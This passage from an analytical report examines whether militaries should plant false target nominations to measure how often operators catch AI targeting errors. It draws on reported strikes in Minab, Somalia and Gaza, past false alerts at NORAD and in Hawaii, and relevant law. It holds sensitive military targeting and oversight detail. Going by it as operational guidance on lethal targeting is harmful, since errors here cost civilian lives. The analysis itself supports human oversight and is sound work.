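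De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did. Staff declined to investigate 34 per cent of all the cases that the software marked as mandatory and 43 per cent of those it had marked by mistake, so they were only moderately better at refusing the false flags.

Staff did better when the software understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of the understated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. But except at the highest scores, staff showed no clear tendency to resist scores that were too high. This last finding is more relevant to false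 target nominations, which resemble scores that are too high.

The corrected score is also only a prediction, so a child in a wrongly flagged case may still have been in danger. The results also do not prove that staff realised a score was wrong. They could hear the caller's story and open the family's records, so they may have formed their own opinion and given the score little weight. They apparently did not recognise the underlying fault, though De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have if the software had displayed the information behind each score.

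Still, people caught some faulty scores that arose in real work rather than being planted by a researcher, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could see the original records, had time to read them, and had made these decisions before the software arrived. Targeting operators trained only with machine nominations would lack that experience, and those in a fast campaign might also lack the time.

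A targeting force could use the same method without planting anything. After fixing a fault, engineers could run the corrected software on stored sensor data, identify the nominations the fault had caused, and look up how operators had responded. These would be real machine errors from live work, with no artefacts and no need for a release block. The method would cover only known faults, and analysts would still have to confirm what the objects were, because the corrected software could also be wrong.

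### How far a missed plant can go

Whether an organisation can safely plant false items depends largely on what happens when someone accepts one, and how long others have to intervene.

| Setting | Result of accepting or missing a plant | Time left to prevent lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated phishing | The employee opens a harmless page | No deadline |
| Airport screening | The screener's record shows a miss | No deadline |
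| Recorded targeting feeds | The operator's record shows a miss | No deadline |
| Crime laboratory | An analyst writes a wrong report on a fictional case | Days or weeks, until someone acts on the report |
| Gravitational waves | Scientists analyse a false signal and prepare a paper | Months, until publication |
| Live targeting queue | Forces may move, and a weapon may fire | Possibly seconds or minutes |

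The table omits child welfare because nobody planted those errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues say a randomised trial of such errors would not be ethically feasible. Deliberately giving a real family a wrong score could lead to a needless investigation or leave a child in danger, although a completely fictional call would put no child at risk. A false label on a live detection creates the same problem as a wrong score for a real family.

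Live targeting is the most dangerous setting in the table because the harm is permanent and there is little time to prevent it. LIGO could keep a planted signal secret for six months because every scientist would be told about it before publication. A targeting force would have to rely on software to immediately stop each planted target that an operator approved.

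## Military case reports: real targeting errors and simulated data in live systems

Armed forces already use targeting software in combat, and some of its errors have become public. Those cases don't show how many false nominations operators refused and how many they approved, which is the reason to plant some. Simulated attacks have also entered live warning systems by accident, which is evidence of the danger of planting.

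### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 dead, while a later UN mission counted 157. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base, and satellite images studied by Amnesty International show that it was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

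This looks like an extreme case of an outdated record. The building stood where the target file put it, but it had been outside the base for about ten years or more. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) also considers old data the likely cause. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises what officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg. They described flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline goes further than those findings, in which AI is one of several contributing factors.

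The role of AI remains unsettled. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. It is not publicly known who approved the target, how long they looked at it or which records they opened. It is also unclear whether Maven identified the building itself or passed on an entry that somebody had put on a target list years before. If it passed on an old entry, the original mistake was human and would not belong in a catch rate for machine errors.

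If Maven nominated the school and an operator approved it, operators missed at least one error. If they rejected k other false nominations that day and approved no others, their catch rate was k/(k + 1), which is zero if k is 0, 90 per cent if k is 9 and 99 per cent if k is 99. Nobody outside the military knows k. The other 1,000 or so targets of the first day may also include errors that no reporter has found.

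The strike has changed the system that operators use. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, although the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike. Keating adds that Palantir upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. If the new check works, it will remove the most obviously outdated records, and operators will see mainly the errors that both pieces of software missed. Planted errors copied from before the upgrade would then be too easy to catch.

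The upgrade also makes it possible to repeat the Allegheny County method by running the new check on the stored nominations from February. No such study is public.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported an AI error that people caught before anyone was hurt. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

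*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

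CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a news agency story, notes that Central Command did not immediately comment. The case also differs from a target nomination because a chatbot produced the error when answering a question, and the military planned to board the ship, not strike it.

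The case still shows how far a false item can travel before somebody catches it. The analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, and officials rejected it only after forces had moved. A barrier that only stopped weapons from firing would not have kept those aircraft on the ground. The standard format apparently also made the report look more trustworthy. If an operator retyped a planted nomination as an ordinary report, the new text would lack the plant's hidden identifier, and a search for copies would miss it.

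Cases like this one also give a distorted picture of how often people catch errors. The near miss became news because aircraft took off. If the analyst had noticed the mistake at once and deleted the answer, probably nobody would have heard of it. Such early catches may be very common, but they are missing from the public record.

### Project Maven in Somalia

In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, which records civilian harm, published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates that arrival to December 2017, relying on Katrina Manson's book about the programme. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the Intercept version and gives the counts.

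| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The difference in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence that the underlying risk changed. There were about nine such strikes in the first period and 31 in the second, and a difference in share this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time if the risk had stayed the same.

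Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Maven may have contributed by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi's narrower conclusion that the data contain no evidence that AI reduced harm is sound.

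The Airwars figures also contain no catch rate, because Airwars counts strikes rather than nominations. Mistaken strikes could have doubled because Maven made twice as many false nominations, even if operators caught the same share of them as before.

Manson's figures for the early software don't fill the gap. Bot Mutiny reports that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10. The Intercept does not apply those figures to Somalia, where the developers had gathered much of their training video. "Detection accuracy" can also mean the share of real objects that the software finds, which doesn't measure how many of its nominations are false.

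Shabibi describes a strike during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, known as Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

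The commander approved a false target if Barakat is right, but the approval was correct if the military is right. Either way, the software may not have made a mistake, because there was a vehicle on the road and the dispute is about who was inside. Anyone compiling a catch rate would have to decide whether this attack counts as a machine error at all and which cell of the table it belongs in.

### Lavender

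In 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine described Lavender as a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Keating summarises the main allegations, that as many as 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong and that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp". +972's sources, Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, said that the error rate came from a manual check of a few hundred cases, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

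If the 10 per cent figure is accurate, it is the share of nominations that were false, not the share of those errors that people caught. If operators approved everything, 10 per cent of their approvals would be false, compared with 5.3 per cent if they caught half of the errors and rejected no correct nominations.

The reported 20-second check could catch a woman whom the system had marked as a male fighter, but not a male teacher marked the same way. An operator could carry out the check perfectly and still approve almost every mistaken nomination of a man. A test team that planted only the errors the check was designed to find would report a high catch rate and miss this problem.

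### Auditing recordings instead of planting

The US Navy has looked for sonar operators' mistakes by replaying real recordings, whereas earlier experiments injected artificial signals into sonar tasks. *SPEARS* (Ravitz, 2002) describes a system for re-analysing the recordings ashore. Destroyers and cruisers recorded their sonar data on tape. After a ship returned to port, expert analysts in Norfolk or San Diego replayed the tapes, confirmed the submarine detections that the crew had marked and looked for others that the crew had missed.

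The analysts could reproduce the crew's screen exactly. Their display ashore also showed Doppler information, the change in pitch that shows whether an object is moving towards or away from the ship. One standard shipboard display left this out, so the analysts could spot a submarine that the crew had no good way of noticing. They could also review many hours of data much faster than real time.

Their reports went to commanding officers, who learned how well their sonar teams had done, and to the engineers. If crews had trouble with slow-moving contacts, for example, laboratories could develop a better display. Ravitz describes how the system worked but gives no detection rates.

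A targeting force could similarly record each nomination, the operator's screen, the other records available at the time and the decision. Independent analysts would later judge a sample twice, first seeing only what the operator saw and then everything that has since come to light. If they approve the pipe lorry as a target from the operator's screen but recognise it in later footage, the force needs better data or a better display. If they reject it from the operator's screen, the operator probably missed something visible.

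Such an audit could estimate the catch rate on real errors, the false rejection rate and the prevalence of false nominations from one sample, without changing that prevalence. Operators might still work harder if they knew that someone would review some of their decisions, but they could not tell which ones.

The main statistical difficulty is that errors are rare among approved nominations. In the first case of the invented log, operators rejected 135 nominations, 40 of them false, and approved 865, 10 of them false. Suppose auditors examine every rejection but only 200 approvals, and find two errors among those. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for the error rate among approvals runs from about 0.3 to 3.6 per cent, or 2 to 31 of the 865. The catch rate could therefore be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. Auditors would have to examine most of the approvals to narrow that range.

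Establishing ground truth is harder. The Navy's tapes did not contain the submarine's position. After a planned exercise, analysts could compare the detections with the track of the friendly vessel that had played the target. They had no such record for encounters with foreign submarines, and most wartime nominations lack one too.

| What happened to the nomination | What may later show what the object was | What often stays unknown |
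|---|---|---|
| The operator approved it and a weapon hit it | Video from before the strike, secondary explosions, visits by investigators | Whose vehicle it was and who was inside |
| The operator approved it but nobody attacked | Later video, if a sensor kept watching | What it was carrying |
| The operator rejected it | Later video, or the object's own behaviour, such as a missile launch | The identity of most vehicles that drove away |

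Even a few unresolved cases can greatly change the estimated catch rate. Suppose auditors examine all 865 approvals, confirm 10 errors and cannot identify 43 objects, or 5 per cent. The catch rate is 80 per cent if all 43 were valid targets, but 43 per cent if none were. Unresolved rejections would widen the range further. Excluding the unresolved cases would make the estimate wrong if a burned-out civilian lorry is harder to identify than a burned-out launcher.

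Auditors also can't rely on the force's own damage assessments. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) compared US Africa Command's official count of two civilians killed in Somalia with an Airwars estimate of 71 to 139. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that in 2025 the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. An audit would need witnesses, hospital records and outside investigators as well as drone footage.

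The Navy addressed this by running exercises in which it controlled the target. The closest equivalent in targeting is to park a lorry on a closed range and wait for the software to mistake it for a launcher. Wartime audits and range tests would complement each other, because audits can show which errors occur in war, while on a range the testers know for certain what the target is.

### The false attack of 9 November 1979

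Planting false nominations in a live queue depends on keeping test data separate from real data while both run through the same system. The best-known failure to keep them separate happened at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which watched for missile attacks on the United States and Canada from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado.

On the morning of 9 November 1979, a large Soviet missile attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based nuclear missiles. The attack was a test scenario that had entered the computers that produced live warnings. Two official reports examined the incident: *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by the senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, and *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981), by the General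 Accounting Office, the auditor of Congress.

Duty officers called a conference of senior commanders to assess the threat. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, about ten fighters launched from bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Meanwhile, officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites that should have detected the missiles, and none had. After about six minutes, the commanders concluded that there was no attack.

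In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan traces the incident to a software test whose data crossed into the live system in a way that engineers could not reproduce. Popular accounts usually blame someone who loaded a training tape by mistake. If Sagan is right, a rule about handling tapes would not have prevented the incident. NORAD's main remedy was to set up a test facility away from the mountain, where engineers could try out software without a connection to the live warning system.

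A different kind of test data caused two more false alarms in June 1980. NORAD continually tested its communication lines by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty computer chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so other commands received warnings of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD later changed the test messages so they no longer looked like attack reports.

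A team that plants nominations in a live queue cannot use that remedy, because the plants have to look real. Only a hidden identifier and a list of locations distinguish them from real nominations, so a small fault in either could have the same effect as the chip.

### An exercise that became a real alert

On 13 January 2018, mobile phones across Hawaii received a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It ended with "This is not a drill." The Federal Communications Commission investigated and published *Report and Recommendations: Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert* that April.

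A night-shift supervisor at the state's emergency agency decided to run an unannounced drill as the day shift took over. The day supervisor misunderstood the plan and was not there to oversee the drill. The night supervisor telephoned the officers on duty, pretending to be from US Pacific Command, and gave a recorded-style message. It included the phrase "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also the words "this is not a drill", which did not belong in the script. Other officers realised it was a drill, but the one at the alert console later said he had believed the attack was real. He selected the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" when the software asked whether he was sure.

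The software showed the same confirmation prompt before a test as before a real alert, and it did not require a second person to agree. The agency stopped further transmissions within minutes but took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because it had not prepared one. It then required two people for every alert and test. A state inquiry found that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

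In Hawaii, a person mistook the exercise for a real attack and used the normal controls to send a new, real message, so no simulated data leaked. An operator who believes a planted launcher is real could similarly create a fire mission by hand for the same coordinates. A release block that checks for the planted target's identifier would let that mission through, because the mission would not have that identifier. The second block described earlier, which rejects any mission aimed at a planted location, might stop it.

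The case also weakens the argument that most operators would recognise a test when it mattered, because although most of the officers recognised this test, the one who did not was at the console.

### Simulated aircraft in live training

Military aviation deliberately mixes real and simulated objects, and has developed safeguards for doing so. Littler and colleagues report that most military aircraft have a training mode, and that pilots on instrumented ranges practise combat with captive missiles, which stay attached to the aircraft. As of 2019, only a few experimental ranges had displayed simulated enemies on a live aircraft's screens, under carefully arranged conditions.

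Their design rules include two requirements that are in tension. The aircraft must show a simulated enemy as if its own sensors had found it, and the crew must be able to switch the simulation off and be certain that no simulated data remains. The displays can also have intermediate modes that let the crew tell which objects are real.

Flying rules protect the crew even if the display misleads them. Opposing aircraft normally stay in separate altitude bands until each pilot has seen every adversary. Pilots can never see a simulated aircraft through the window, so if a group mixed real and simulated aircraft, the two sides would have to stay apart for the whole exercise, which is safe but prevents close combat practice.

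Littler and colleagues therefore suggest ways to remove simulated aircraft before the real ones meet. The software can make the simulated aircraft turn and run, or destroy them at long range as if another fighter had shot them down. It can also direct the first simulated missiles at them, so that only real aircraft come within sight. They tried some of these behaviours, which looked reasonable in some situations and completely unrealistic in others.

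These safeguards show that simulated objects can share a screen with real ones, but they come from engineers at a company that develops such systems, and the paper gives no rate of accidents or near misses. They also depend on conditions that a live targeting queue lacks. Everyone in the air has agreed to take part, pilots can look out of the window, and a captive missile cannot leave the aircraft whatever the software does. In a live queue, an operator who approves a planted nomination may be connected to a loaded launcher and have only the same screen to check against.

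### How likely an escape would be, and what it would do

The NORAD and Hawaii incidents show that an exercise can trigger a real response, but not how often this happens. Nobody has published the number of tests that warning centres ran without trouble, so the rate can't be calculated. The errors in Minab and Somalia also lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

A force could count the escapes from its own planting programme, but it would learn very slowly how often they happen. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one approved plant in 10,000 escapes, it would need about 30,000 approved plants with no escapes. The invented force described earlier, whose operators approve 400 plants a year, would need 75 years. Engineers could send millions of plants through a disconnected copy of the system in a few days. That would find faults in the block itself, but not a wrong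 setting on the live version or a person who mistakes the exercise for a real event.

A single escape would add little to the number of mistaken attacks. At a planting rate of 3 per cent, that force would review about 65,000 of the machine's own nominations a year. If 1 per cent of them were false and operators approved a fifth of those, they would make about 130 mistaken approvals a year. A single block that fails once in a thousand times would let one plant escape every two and a half years, adding one to the roughly 320 mistaken approvals made in that time. Planting in the live queue could therefore save lives overall if it led to even a small improvement that recorded feeds could not achieve, but no evidence yet shows that it would.

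That calculation assumes that plants get past the blocks one at a time. In 1979, an entire simulated attack entered the live system at once. If a software update changed the format of the hidden identifier and both blocks failed to read it correctly, every approved plant would get through until somebody noticed. With 30 plants among 1,000 nominations a day, operators who approved a fifth of the plants would release six false attacks a day.

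People might not notice in time, either. NORAD's commanders needed about six minutes to recognize a false warning, although they had independent sensors and were ready to doubt it. At the pace of the first day in Iran, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, forces would strike about four targets in six minutes. A force that did plant false targets in a live queue should therefore insert each one only after the test team has confirmed that the last one is gone.

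## Law, command acceptance and cost

Hunter and colleagues make the strongest published case against planting false nominations in live operations. They recommend reliance drills, which use planted mistakes, for hospitals, banks, law firms and software companies, but recommend them for armed forces only in a dedicated training environment.

### Why military drills might belong in training

Hunter and colleagues set out a procedure with five steps.

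1. **Decide how to impair the AI.** The mistake must not be too obvious, but it must be bad enough that following it reveals over-reliance. Where speed matters as well as accuracy, investigators have to judge how wrong the advice can be before its speed stops being worth having.
2. **Assess the risk.** Unannounced drills during normal work show most accurately how people behave. Drills in a test environment are safer but less realistic.
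3. **Run the drill.**
4. **Look for collateral harm.** If somebody followed the false advice, investigators find and repair the damage. They also watch for anxiety, excessive scepticism and people who turn to unmonitored AI tools to escape the drills.
5. **Correct over-reliance.** A warning comes first, then a course for people who keep failing. If many people fail, the organisation changes its procedures or, in an extreme case, removes the AI.

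The second step determines where a drill may take place. Investigators should choose a realistic drill only if they are confident they can stop it before it causes serious harm. Hunter and colleagues expect investigators to be less confident where people work under time pressure, make open-ended or irreversible decisions, or have few fail-safes. Approving a strike is irreversible and often done under time pressure. Their clearest example of a risk that is always too high is nuclear command and control, where they consider it extremely dangerous for an AI system ever to mislead its user.

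People may choose differently in training than at work, as the paper acknowledges, but it includes no estimate of the difference. The paper is a proposal with no drill results, so it can't show whether the lost realism would change a catch rate by one percentage point or by twenty.

In Hunter and colleagues' own medical example, doctors use an AI system to draft emails to patients, and a few drafts contain planted mistakes. They consider this fairly safe in live work because the hospital could prevent doctors from sending any email during a drill (a release block) and most emails can wait. If the test is whether investigators can stop a drill in time, a live targeting queue with a dependable release block might pass it too.

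The hospital comparison is weaker than it looks because a targeting block has to stop the planted nominations and let the real ones through, while a block that stops every email doesn't have to tell them apart. A force could copy the hospital's arrangement only by handing all real work to another cell during the drill, and recorded feeds would then work just as well.

A better reply is that an unmeasured catch rate is dangerous too. A cell that reviews 500 nominations a day, 3 per cent of them planted, needs about 16 days to see 246 plants. In that time it also reviews about 7,950 of the machine's own nominations. If 1 per cent of those are false and operators miss a fifth of them, they approve about 16 false targets. If they catch errors only as often as the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment did, they approve about 64. A commander who has never measured the catch rate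 cannot tell which of these figures is closer to the cell's own.

That is a good argument for measuring, but it can also be done with recorded feeds, so the case for live planting depends on what it adds. Suppose operators catch 80 per cent of planted nominations in recorded sessions but would catch only 70 per cent on a real shift. The commander would then expect 16 mistaken approvals when the true number was 24. That would be worth knowing, though an audit of real approvals might reveal it without planting anything.

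### Constant care and feasible verification

The main treaty on the conduct of attacks is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. More than 170 states are parties, including Britain, France and Germany. The United States signed but never ratified it, although American military policy also requires feasible precautions to protect civilians.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Britain declared on ratification that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

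A lawyer who thought planting unlawful would probably begin with the duty of constant care. A force that deliberately gives its operators false targets makes verification harder, because plants take up time and may lead operators to treat real nominations as tests. If a plant leads to a real strike that kills a farm worker, the force cannot call the death an ordinary intelligence error, because its own staff knew the target was false.

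The definition of an attack in Additional Protocol I supports the case for allowing plants. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and a false nomination that never leads to a strike involves no violence. The duty to verify targets therefore applies to the real nominations around the plant. The duty of constant care is broader because it covers military operations in general, which presumably includes how a force runs its nomination queue. Article 37's ban on perfidy doesn't prohibit plants, because perfidy means betraying an adversary's confidence and plants mislead a force's own operators.

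Planting could also help a force meet its duties. If the force relies on a human check to verify targets, it has good reason to find out whether the check works. A commander who learns that operators miss a third of outdated records can add a second reviewer, and would find it hard to argue later that doing so was not feasible. But Article 57 requires a force to verify targets and does not expressly require it to test the people who verify them, so it is easier to argue that the treaty permits planting than that it requires it.

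When a force can get most of the information from recorded feeds without endangering anybody, a live programme is harder to reconcile with constant care. The force's lawyers would have to explain what the recordings could not reveal and why the block was good enough. Planting false nominations in recorded feeds raises none of these difficulties.

### Weapon reviews

Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can disagree about whether software that only proposes targets is a "means" of warfare, but a cautious reviewer would treat it as one because its output influences whom the force attacks.

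Reviewers who approve target-nomination software because a person checks every nomination are assuming that the person catches errors. Planting false nominations in recorded feeds could test that assumption before the system enters service. Without such a test, reviewers have to rely on the fact that the software requires a person's approval.

The catch rate may change after the review. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), an article on weapons reviews, starts from the point that battlefield technology changes faster than military institutions. Article 36 sets no timetable for repeating a review, but guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review weapons again after significant modifications. A fall in the catch rate after a software update would be a sensible reason to repeat the review.

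Planting false targets during live operations would modify the targeting system, so it would require another review in addition to the one for which the programme supplies evidence. Reviewers would have to examine a system that deliberately produces false targets, along with evidence of how often its release block fails.

The United States is not bound by Article 36 but conducts legal reviews as a matter of policy. According to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress used the act to add provisions on legal reviews to the rules for approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

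### American policy in 2026

The current American policy is Directive 3000.09. The latest version known to be public, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It is also meant to reduce failures that lead to unintended engagements. Its definition of failure includes breakdowns between people and machines, and an operator's habit of approving false nominations fits that definition.

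The directive doesn't require a measured catch rate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that it has also lacked a clear definition of appropriate human judgment. A catch rate would make the phrase more specific. If operators refuse only one false nomination in five, a commander can hardly say that human judgment controls what the force attacks.

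It is uncertain whether the directive covers software like Maven, which finds and proposes targets but is not a missile or a drone. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no agreed definition internationally either. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The department would have to change its definition, but this would bring the operator's approval clearly within the policy.

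On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive and told it to review the text every year. No public report of a new version has been found, but the department may still have met the deadline.

Other orders in the memorandum could affect a planting programme. It calls for standard methods of testing AI systems and for a plan that includes an AI test range, which would be suitable for staging physical test scenes such as a parked lorry full of pipes. It also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can degrade or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor that planted false nominations would be deliberately degrading the system's output, so the contract would have to authorise this explicitly.

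In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require systems to let people intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Planted nominations would need clear labels in those records so that later investigators could tell them from real ones. A planted nomination that got past one safeguard and was stopped by the next would belong in the repository as a near miss.

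None of the provisions that the Arms Control Association describes would require a force to measure how often its operators catch machine errors. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### What operators would have to accept

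Soldiers can refuse very little of their training, so a force would mostly notify them about planted nominations rather than ask for their consent. It can tell operators that plants exist, who will see the results and what may happen if they miss one. If the force wants to produce general findings about human judgement as well as check its own crews, American rules on human-subjects research normally require informed consent.

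A planted nomination is harder on people than a fake email. An operator who approves the pipe lorry believes that people are about to die as a result, and then learns that the dead would have been farm workers. Some operators will find the shock useful, but others may be badly shaken or resent the force for tricking them. Hunter and colleagues propose that debriefers tell military operators about mental health services even after drills in a training environment.

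The military experiments described earlier measured how cadets judged advice, not how they would feel about secret tests on duty. A force could find out how its operators feel about such tests by surveying them anonymously before and after a trial with recorded feeds. It should ask whether a test has ever made them hesitate over a target they believed was real, and whether they would admit to recognising a planted target.

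Punishing misses would probably damage the measurement, because operators could protect their scores by rejecting everything doubtful or suspending the tests. Scores based on a few plants are also too noisy to support a penalty. It makes sense to use individual results for coaching and keep them out of disciplinary files, except in cases of deliberate neglect, such as approving a whole queue unread. An operator who misses most of a hundred plants should not keep approving strikes alone, but assigning a second reviewer solves that problem without a reprimand.

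When many operators miss the same kind of plant, the procedure is probably at fault. Hunter and colleagues suggest a checklist for military operators in that case. A checklist that requires the date of the latest image would help any operator deal with outdated records.

Planting false nominations can also erode trust in true warnings, especially rare ones. If a launcher that is about to fire appears in the queue once every ten days, and the test team plants an equally urgent false one just as often, half of these warnings are tests and an operator has reason to doubt each one. If the team plants only ordinary mistakes, such as misidentified lorries and outdated records, nearly every urgent warning remains real. The team can test urgent cases in recorded sessions, where a moment's doubt does no harm.

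### Why a commander might prefer not to know

Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observe that the June memorandum places accountability for AI use within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The commander who has to approve a planting programme therefore has a strong reason to want to know the catch rate, but also a reason to avoid recording a bad one, because it could embarrass them.

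Article 86 of Additional Protocol I sharpens this conflict. Superiors can be responsible for a subordinate's breach if they had information that should have warned them of it and did not take all feasible measures to prevent it. An operator's honest mistake is not usually such a breach, so a low catch rate would not by itself make a commander criminally liable. But it would make it difficult to claim later that nobody could have known the check was weak.

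The incentives that Hunter and colleagues expect to encourage drills elsewhere are weak in armed forces. These incentives include cheaper insurance, a better reputation with customers, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which deals with over-reliance on high-risk systems. Armed forces do not usually insure their strikes, and the act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Commanders will probably measure catch rates only if somebody above them orders it.

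Recent American policy could be used to argue for or against planting false nominations. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from GAO, the audit office of Congress, says the department's January strategy puts speed first but also calls for metrics of how new AI capabilities affect the mission. A catch rate would be such a metric. The department also presents responsible AI as a way to build trust and so speed up adoption, and a commander could defend a planting programme on the same grounds.

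The Pentagon may lack the people to run a programme of planted false nominations. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's survey of ten officials working on AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps to teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Ten officials are too few to represent the department's 378 reported uses of AI, and some of their projects were at an early stage, but their answers don't suggest that monitoring is routine.

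### Allies, the public and secrecy

An ally that shares a targeting picture may receive a planted nomination without having agreed to the programme. If its forces act on the false nomination, they do so under their own law and rules of engagement, and the force that planted it has misled a partner about where to attack. Allies therefore need to know about the programme in advance, even if the force keeps false nominations off shared networks. Exchange officers in the cell need the same notice as everyone else.

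Public reaction is harder to predict. Feeding false targets to people with access to weapons sounds reckless, and if a single one escaped the test, it would confirm that impression. But according to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions, and a measured catch rate would be direct evidence on that question. A programme limited to recorded feeds would be much easier to defend, because the force could truthfully say that no false target came near a weapon.

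Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy could use a list of the planted nominations that operators miss to design decoys or provoke an attack on civilians. The overall catch rate reveals much less. A force could publish that rate after a delay, together with the false rejection rate and a description of the method, and keep the images classified. Legislators and inspectors with clearance could see the rest.

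Classified test results may still be disclosed. Investigators of a mistaken strike would want the records, a court might order a force to produce some of them, and the press obtained the failure rates of covert tests at American airports. Commanders who expect disclosure may prefer not to measure at all. Requiring every cell to run the same test would help, because scores would then be normal and a missing one would need an explanation.

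### A worked cost

The following example uses the same cell, which has 500 nominations a day in its queue. Fifteen are plants, which take 15 minutes of operator time at one minute each. Every assumption in the table except the 246 plants is invented for illustration.

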